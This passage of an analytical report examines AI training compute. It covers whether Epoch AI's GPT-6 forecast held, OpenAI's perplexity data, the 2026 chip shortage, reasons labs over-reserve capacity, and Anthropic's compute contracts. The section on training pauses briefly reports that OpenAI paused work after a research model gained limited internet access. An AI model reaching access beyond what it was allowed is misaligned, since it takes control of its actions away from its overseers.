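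Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned from an estimate that labs were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a lab that starts with post-training at 1% of pre-training reaches equality in eight months. From then on, tripling post-training doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up the pace for more than a year or two. The gains from post-training that needed little compute would therefore run out at about the time that new data centres opened.

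The forecast had caveats. Good pre-training data or practice tasks for reinforcement learning might run short. The quantity being forecast is also hard to define, since a lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count.

### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company described the training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying they were Grace Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 at the same precision, which allows a rough comparison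 with GPT-4.5.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | About 100,000 Blackwell GPUs |
| H100-equivalents | 40,000 to 100,000 | About 250,000 |
| Length of run | 90 to 165 days | 90 to 120 days |
| H100-equivalent days | 3.6 to 16.5 million | 22.5 to 30 million |

The length of Astra's run is the least well-supported number here. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives it without naming a source and uses it to estimate a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact length. With 250,000 H100-equivalents, Astra would have passed even the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute after 66 days, though a run with lots of reinforcement learning might use its chips less efficiently and need longer. Together with OpenAI's own description, this comparison makes it very likely that Epoch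 AI's forecast was right.

You also predicted that nobody would do a pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027. At 25% utilisation, the figures in the table imply about 5 to 6 × 10^26 operations for Astra's whole run, so this forecast may well hold too.

It is harder to tell whether Epoch AI was right for the reasons it gave. OpenAI had far more chips by 2026, and even if pre-training had stalled, it could have used them for a bigger run by putting the extra compute into reinforcement learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals when asked whether Astra had a newly pre-trained base, but he said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but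 doesn't specify how much each contributed.

### What the perplexity figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published some direct evidence about its pre-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text. A base model is one that has been pre-trained but not yet post-trained.

The measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

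log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and score a log-perplexity of zero. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers measure this on held-out text, meaning text they have kept out of the training data. Pachocki used OpenAI's internal code.

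GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Recent models score below 0.8. One that scored about 0.76, or a probability of 47% by the same calculation, was the first to produce a series of new results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

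For this case, the timing of changes in the models' perplexity scores matters more than the scores themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and perplexity fell very sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to AI doing some of the work.

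This is fairly strong evidence against the view that pre-training had stopped working. GPT-4.5's extra compute did improve its predictions, although OpenAI evidently decided that the improvement wasn't worth the price in 2025. When OpenAI returned to pre-training, the scores improved again. The Information's sources could still have been right that particular changes failed at full size in 2024, and the two years of research that Brockman mentioned may have fixed the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that he also described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year effort, so Spud was probably GPT-5.5.

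The flat stretch is in some doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new ones were 5% longer on average (an invented figure), a model that predicted the same text as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. OpenAI's pre-training may therefore have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the scores suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

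A model's perplexity also can't confirm the compute forecast. A lab can lower perplexity with more compute, better data or a better architecture, and OpenAI hasn't separated their effects, so GPT-5.5 may have matched GPT-4.5 with much less compute.

The largest omission is post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. This kind of reasoning was the main advance behind GPT-5. If OpenAI had published these scores in August 2025, an outsider could easily have concluded that the company had made almost no progress since GPT-4.

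Scores are also difficult to compare between labs, because labs use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model with GPT-5.6 Sol's base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. MAI-2's base model scored 0.819, close to the score of Sol's.

### Sora and the 2026 training pauses

In spring 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app. The Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reports that it did so partly to free computing power for coding and business products that would run on Spud. Demand for such products was growing quickly, and customers' use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, described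 "very tough trades" over projects that OpenAI wasn't pursuing because it lacked compute.

Brockman also gave Kantrowitz a technical reason. OpenAI had built Sora very differently from the GPT models, and it was hard to keep developing both with limited computing power. He ranked a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems above everything else, and said OpenAI wouldn't have enough computing power even for those two. OpenAI kept some Sora research going for use in robotics.

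Closing Sora let OpenAI move chips to other uses without buying more, so a change like this needn't appear in its total spending. The reported reasons for the closure have more to do with serving customers than with making room for a giant training run, though an outsider might have taken it as a sign of one. A run was already under way when Sora closed. *GPT 6* collects remarks from 12 March in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was training a model at its Abilene site in Texas.

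Spending can also rise with no extra training. According to the Wall Street Journal story, a Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. At the higher price, a lab renting chips would have paid 48% more for the same run.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, while it still had the chips. The pause followed a research model gaining limited internet access, as OpenAI explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 18 August, it had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios.

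A cluster like the one that trained Astra would cost between $66 million and $92 million for those eleven days, at the $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour that Infobae assumes. OpenAI may have used the chips for other work during the pause. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would have owed the same amount whether or not it used them, so an outsider tracking its spending would have seen no sign of the pause.

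A pause can still delay the next model, and outsiders may then wrongly suspect that a training method has failed. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold.

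## Why a lab reserves more computing than its training plans need

OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-6 Astra in three or four months. Labs now often have to rent computing for several years at a time, and nobody knows what a lab will be training that far ahead. Some of the capacity they reserve must therefore have a purpose other than the next run. One possibility is capacity locking, which means reserving computing without a particular training run in mind, either to be sure of having it or to keep it from rivals.

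### The computing shortage of 2026

By autumn 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more per hour than a year earlier. The figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and was reported in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times. Cloud providers had begun to ask for contracts of several years, often with up to 30% of the cost in advance, and sometimes for a guarantor. CoreWeave, one of the largest sellers of AI computing, had already raised its minimum term for smaller customers from one year to three in late 2025, according to the Hindustan Times story from April.

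Estimates of the price rise vary by source. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the data firm Ornn showing that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October, while rents for the newer H200 rose 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had in January, although chips normally lose value with age. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

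The shortage eased a little in November, when contract prices for Nvidia's recent B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10%. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports Elon Musk's view that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large blocks with fast networks were getting more expensive. Musk's company SpaceX rents out large blocks, so he has an interest in saying this. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that new American limits on shipping chips to some countries had also helped create spare capacity in parts of Asia.

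### Ordering too much when supply is short

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models a manufacturer that, if it can't fill all its orders, shares out what it has in proportion to the size of each order.

Suppose three labs each need 100,000 chips, and the supplier has 150,000 to divide in proportion to their orders. If each lab orders what it needs, each gets 50,000. If one orders 200,000 instead, it gets 75,000 and the other two get 37,500 each. But the other two can also inflate their orders. If all three order 200,000, each gets 50,000 again, and the supplier has orders for 600,000 chips when the labs need 300,000.

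A padded order is risky because the supplier may have enough chips to fill it. The first lab would then receive 200,000 chips, 100,000 more than it needs. If a shortage and a sufficient supply are equally likely, and the other labs order honestly, padding is worthwhile only if a missing chip costs the lab more than four times as much as a spare one. Lee and colleagues prove that some padding is rational under fairly general conditions, even when buyers must keep whatever they receive. Free cancellation encourages more padding, since a spare chip then costs nothing.

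A take-or-pay contract should make spare chips expensive unless the lab may rent them to someone else. Because rents rose in 2026, a lab with that right could have made money on chips it never needed.

Hewlett-Packard had this trouble when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many were real. Lee and colleagues' *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) reports that many resellers cancelled their orders once the company could supply them freely, which cost the company millions of dollars in excess stock and unnecessary capacity. Cisco, which makes network equipment, later wrote off more than $2.5 billion of stock because of inflated orders, according to Goncalves's *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (2002).

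The same problem affects statements about the size of the AI shortage. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (Bao and Zhang, 2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply met only about 70% of demand. If he was counting orders, real demand may have been lower. By counting orders, the supplier in the example would think it could meet a quarter of demand when it could meet half.

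Companies that rent out AI computing may not divide it in proportion to orders, and their stricter terms resemble the remedy Lee and colleagues suggest, which is to limit a buyer's freedom to change its order. In one type of contract Lee and colleagues describe, the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then take the goods. Such terms should discourage imaginary orders, but the Hindustan Times reports that some AI companies still sign for more capacity than they need because they can't be sure of getting it.

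Construction delays are another reason to reserve extra computing. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann, 2026) cites reports that developers had delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centers due to open in the United States. Suppose a lab needs one gigawatt by a set date, and each one-gigawatt site has an independent, even chance of being ready. The lab would have to sign for four sites to be more than 90% sure of having at least one. On average two would be ready in time, and the lab might eventually have to pay for all four. A shortage of electrical parts can delay every site at once, so spreading orders across sites helps less than this calculation suggests.

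A lab that reserves computing out of caution is likely to take whatever chips it can get soonest, from several suppliers. Once chips become easier to find, it is also likely to sublet them or let contracts lapse, whereas a lab planning a large run would keep them. If the fall in prices in November 2026 continues, outsiders may be able to use this difference to tell the two kinds of lab apart.

### Keeping computing from rivals

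Firms may also hold spare capacity to deter new competitors. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that established firms can keep a newcomer out by holding enough capacity to make its entry unprofitable, even if some of that capacity goes unused when nobody enters. He thought this worked partly because such investments are irreversible.

Suppose a lab rents chips at $2 an hour each and spends another $0.50 an hour to run them. If it can cancel the rental, it will stop serving customers once a chip earns less than $2.50 an hour. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $2 whether or not it uses the chip, so it will keep serving them at any price above $0.50. A newcomer that hasn't signed a contract needs $2.50 to break even, so it can foresee losing a price war.

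The right to resell removes the threat, because a lab that could rent its chips to someone else for $2 would again lose money by serving customers for less than $2.50. A contract can therefore deter anyone in this way only if it rules out both cancellation and resale.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established firm's early decisions affect what a newcomer expects to happen. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, he also corrected Spence. In Spence's model, idle capacity deterred entry through a threat that the firm wouldn't want to carry out, so a sensible newcomer would ignore it. Later theory partly rescued the idea. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) showed that a firm may hold idle capacity to keep others out. Deterrence works in their model because rivals need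 time to build, and AI labs do face long lead times.

A blunter version is to buy up supplies so that rivals can't have them. Avenel and Christin (2011), in *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, show that this can be profitable when the supplier's capacity is limited, but becomes far too expensive when the supplier can produce plenty. They also show how hard the motive is to prove. In early 2001 France Télécom and its internet subsidiary Wanadoo ordered almost all the ADSL modems that the only approved maker could produce, and competitors struggled to get any. Avenel and Christin say it still isn't clear whether Wanadoo meant to deprive its competitors of modems or to secure its own supply. Accusations of this kind have rarely if ever succeeded in court.

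Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical product industries, using individual cases and statistical models of when firms invested. He found that established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter newcomers. If they had done so often, we would expect them to have expanded earlier relative to demand than newcomers did, since newcomers had less reason to deter entry, but the two groups generally invested in similar ways. In a companion study, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman (1987) found that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer had arrived.

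Chemical plants are an imperfect guide to AI computing. A lab can always use spare chips for its own research, so it might hold extra capacity at less cost than a chemical company could. But for the same reason, its chips may never sit idle, which makes it hard to use idle chips to deter anyone. An outsider should probably start with a low probability for deterrence as the explanation and look for chips that a lab keeps idle, or refuses to rent out, while rivals are offering good prices.

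The closest thing to evidence from a large lab is an OpenAI memo from April 2026. According to Tangermann, OpenAI boasted in the memo that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, compared with seven or eight for Anthropic by the end of 2027, and said its lead was widening. The two dates are three years apart, so the comparison may exaggerate OpenAI's lead. The memo shows that OpenAI wanted people to notice its capacity, but not that it bought the capacity to keep Anthropic from getting it.

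### Paying for the chance to scale

A lab that hasn't found its training recipe may still reserve a large cluster, because finding the recipe and having nowhere to run it would be a serious setback.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's research has a probability p of succeeding this year. Reserving a cluster for next year costs $1 billion. If the research succeeds, a large run on the cluster will be worth $5 billion. If it fails, the lab can rent the cluster out for $600 million. A lab that hasn't reserved anything and then succeeds has to wait for chips, and its late run will make a profit of only $1 billion. In billions of dollars,

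value of reserving = 5p + 0.6(1 − p) − 1

value of waiting = p

Reserving is better whenever p is above about 12%. At p = 0.3, the lab will probably never do the run, but reserving is still worth $920 million, compared with $300 million for waiting.

This threshold depends heavily on the terms of the contract. If the lab could cancel by paying only a $100 million fee, reserving would be worthwhile at a probability of success as low as 3%. If it could neither cancel nor resell, the probability would have to exceed 25%. A strict contract is therefore better evidence of confidence than a loose one, though the lab may be confident about something other than its training plans, such as its sales.

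If the lab could count on getting the same chips next year at a 60% higher price, a lab whose research succeeded would make $3.4 billion by waiting. Reserving early, with the right to resell, would then be the better choice only if the chance of success were above 40%. When chips are scarce, even labs that put their chances much lower have good reason to sign.

An AI lab that waits to see how much computing it needs may find that others have taken the chips, so uncertainty can be a reason to reserve more. For a firm that can still build later, economists usually treat uncertainty as a reason to build less. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that such a firm should build much less capacity if it is unsure of future demand and can't undo the investment, because building now means giving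 up the chance to wait and learn more.

A lab that reserves extra computing as an option would want delivery in stages, with the later stages due after it has the results of its experiments. It would also pay extra for the right to expand the order or withdraw from it. An outsider could learn more from which of those rights the lab uses, and when, than from the original announcement.

### Customers and suppliers

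Expected sales are a more ordinary reason for a large reservation, and may explain most of it at the biggest labs. OpenAI's cost of running its models rose fourfold in 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI took in $13 billion that year and forecast revenue of more than $280 billion by 2030. If OpenAI believed that forecast, it would expect to need far more inference compute even if its training runs stopped growing.

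Forecasts of demand can be badly wrong. The head of Instinct, a young company that makes an AI assistant, has wondered aloud whether to buy computing for 100 million users it doesn't yet have, the Hindustan Times reports. Buying too much could bankrupt such a company, while buying too little would leave its customers unhappy. Some start-ups have had to resell capacity because the demand they predicted never came. An outsider can infer disappointing sales from such a resale, but little about a lab's research.

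A contract for inference can also free up computing for training. In December 2026 Musk asked to rent GB300 chips that were already running, for inference with his company's Grok models. He said this would let SpaceX use all of its Colossus 2 cluster for training, apart from what it had rented to others. IBTimes UK did not report how much he wanted to rent. An outsider who saw only the resulting contract would attribute it to customer demand, though it would also have made room for a larger training run.

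Sometimes the supplier pays part of the cost. NVIDIA (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's headline plan was $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, so NVIDIA's investment could have covered roughly a fifth of the cost.

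Nvidia would get a share of OpenAI in return and sell it more chips. OpenAI would need less cash upfront, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. A lab with this kind of help can order chips on weaker expectations than if it were paying alone. Nvidia has also bought stakes in younger labs, so their orders are also weaker evidence of their training plans.

The deal Nvidia announced was a letter of intent, with details still to be settled. Five months later, according to Business Standard, Nvidia was close to finalizing a $30 billion investment, as part of a round in which OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion. Announcing a large round number can help a lab raise money and help a supplier persuade investors that demand will last, so both have a reason to announce capacity before anyone has decided what to train on it.

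Venture capital firms now do something similar on a smaller scale. Some reserve clusters and rent them to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. An investor at Radical Ventures tells computing suppliers about an investment before the firm has decided to make it, so that chips will be available if needed.

### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In late 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had $1.4 trillion of data-center commitments over the next eight years, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle move opens questions for AI's investment boom* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Tangermann described the $600 billion figure as less than half of what the company originally promised.

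But the two figures cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion covers eight years from late 2025, to about 2033, while the newer figure covers about five years. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion would be $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years, so the reduction would be about 31%. But OpenAI was unlikely to spread it evenly. If its spending rose by 23% a year, the first five years of the $1.4 trillion would come to about $600 billion, and there would have been no reduction.

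The two figures may also measure different things. A lab that rents a site keeps paying for it long after the site opens, so OpenAI could still reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, as its April memo proposed, and pay much of the bill later.

By July the forecast had risen again. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports a total of $750 billion by 2030, while *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports $856 billion, from a presentation to investors that month. The figures may differ because they cover different periods or use different definitions. Rising rents could explain some of the increase since February.

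The contracts behind these totals are more informative, though also incomplete. OpenAI has a $300 billion deal with Oracle and an eight-year, $138 billion agreement with Amazon. It has also promised to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft, but Bao and Zhang could find no published schedule for that spending. These commitments total $688 billion. If all of it were due by 2030, only $62 billion of the $750 billion would remain for every other supplier, so a good part of it is probably due later.

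Even a signed contract may not produce computing on time. Oracle's sites for OpenAI were due to start opening in 2027, but within three months of the deal Oracle had reportedly moved some of them to 2028 because it was short of materials and labor. In September 2026 most of the six gigawatts that OpenAI had contracted from Oracle were still in development. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian lab Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that companies had cancelled many announced projects or built much less than they said they would. A delay or cancellation is poor evidence that a lab has lost faith in its training method, because the builder may be having trouble.

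### What the contract terms suggest

A contract's terms, when outsiders can see them, help distinguish between the explanations better than its total value does. For example, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen, 2026) reports Musk as saying that Anthropic's rentals from SpaceX are fairly short-term and that either side can end them. Cancellation and resale rights are usually secret, but a site's location and chip type often become public. A single large site with fast connections and a firm date suggests a planned training run more than a general fear of shortage, but a lab paying to keep its research options open might order much the same thing.

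The table lists the contract terms to expect under each explanation if the reasoning above is right. Few real contracts will match a single row, because a lab can have several motives at once.

| Explanation | Cancellation rights | Chip type | Sites | Delivery date | Right to resell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned large training run | Little needed | One type, with fast links | One, or a few joined closely | Firm, shortly before the run | Little needed |
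| Precaution in a shortage | Wanted, but hard to get | Whatever is available | Many, from several suppliers | As soon as possible | Very useful |
| Deterring or starving rivals | Given up | The type rivals most need | Wherever supply is tightest | Before rivals can build | Given up |
| Option on research | Worth paying extra for | Suited to a large run | One that can grow in stages | Staged, after key experiments | Useful if the research fails |
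| Expected customer demand | Useful if sales disappoint | Cheapest for running models | Can be many | Rising with forecast sales | Useful if sales disappoint |
| Supplier finance or publicity | Loose, or no binding contract yet | The investor's own | Often not yet named | Distant or vague | Depends on the supplier |

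## Anthropic: what its computing contracts say about its plans

Outsiders seldom learn whether a lab can cancel the computing it has reserved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed the terms of its main contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders can use the prospectus and its amendments to examine whether the contracts look like preparation for a large training run.

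### Computing costs in the first half of 2026

The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows, and the rest are Anthropic's.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
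| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Tom's Hardware got the last row by subtracting the two rows above it from the total. The result is a minimum because free access may have cost less than the amount shown. On this estimate, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs went to its own work, up from just over 50% a year earlier.

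Anthropic's own work includes running Claude for its staff, which is inference rather than model development and may use a lot of computing. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The accounts can't separate experiments from final training runs either. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't disclose how it divides this up. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) says that the company sends capacity wherever it is most productive. Anthropic might use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run an experiment at night, so even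 a complete list of its chips wouldn't show how much training it does.

If final training runs took 9.6% of the $5.93 billion, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $570 million. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, they cost $1.34 billion, and Anthropic's accounts are consistent with either figure.

### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

The table mostly follows Tom's Hardware's list, but the Google minimum is the updated figure from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out AI computing.

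| Partner | Chip | Sum | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
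| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Serious breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time; otherwise breach or missed delivery |
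| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | An estimated $125 to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay commitments. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story published by CNA, quotes the prospectus on the Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon agreement has similar terms.

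The SpaceXAI deal has a similar total but a much shorter term. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The Google and Amazon minimums average about $16.5 billion and $11 billion a year over their terms. For now, Anthropic's largest yearly bill may be for the computing it can most easily give up. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027 and left three months later, it would have paid SpaceXAI about $22 billion from December onward, less than a fifth of the deal's total.

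The Google and Amazon contracts last seven and ten years, and Anthropic can hardly know which training methods it will be using in 2033. To agree to such strict terms, it must be confident that it will still need computing, whatever methods it uses.

Anthropic has to decide in 2027 whether to keep the SpaceXAI deal, and its choice may reveal more about its plans. Keeping the deal while sales are growing slowly would suggest that Anthropic wants the chips for its own models. Dropping it would be harder to interpret, because more Broadcom capacity arrives that year and may be cheaper. SpaceXAI can also end the deal. Its parent company, SpaceX, went public in 2026, so news of such a large cancellation would probably come out.

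### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026, newspapers variously put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion and $900 billion. Much of the apparent growth came from differences in what they counted. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts. The company added the total on 2 November and raised it slightly on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

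| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Six partners, from a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw |
| 26 October | $782 to $807 billion | All the deals in the previous table, with the Google minimum then at $114.5 billion |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, up to 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

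The $518 billion consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Reuters reported that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of the total or would owe it regardless of use. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up that 80%.

The difference between $518 billion and $807 billion is $289 billion. About $150 billion of this is the upper estimate for TPUs arriving from 2028, which Reuters didn't count, and $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, which weren't among the six partners Reuters included. The remaining $53 billion comes from larger figures for SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google.

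Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion leaves out the later TPUs and probably the AMD chips, since neither agreement has a fixed sum. Mint puts the value of such agreements at another $150 to $175 billion. The other seven contracts in the table come to about $644 billion, so roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total must belong to agreements not in the table.

Some of the commitments are probably for data centers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarizes a Fortune article, describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Some agreements last 20 years, which would explain how the commitments reach 2045.

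Fortune's own total was between $542 billion and $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in agreements plus the later TPUs. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at that point, excluding equipment leases, were about $55 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile. The Broadcom leases would account for less than half of the difference.

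According to Infobae, $213.8 billion of the company's total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion without those terms.

Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion for computing in the year to September 2027, and this is the most useful figure for inferring its plans for its next few models. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, so its existing commitments imply an increase of nearly 80%.

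Power estimates also suggest that Anthropic plans to roughly double its computing. The Indian Express reports that the company was expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 to $15 billion a year, so seven gigawatts would cost $70 to $105 billion a year. That is a big increase, but much less dramatic than $900 billion sounds.

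### Did Anthropic buy it for customers?

Anthropic says it bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead for what it was using in mid-2026. It says this is why revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because the amount of computing was already fixed when demand surged. By that timetable, Anthropic chose most of its capacity for the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and fourteen times higher a year later.

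At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei called this difficulty a "cone of uncertainty", in which the range of possible outcomes widens the further ahead a company plans. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025), on the news site Sources, he didn't know whether Anthropic would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, but it already had to choose its computing for 2027. He probably meant annualized revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $68 billion, above the top of his range.

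On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that "you decide the amount of compute first" and that demand then determines how much of it is left for training. He gave a simplified example in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. The middle column below shows his example, and the other two apply the same ratio of $3 of revenue to each $1 spent on inference.

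| Billions of dollars a year | Weak demand | Expected demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
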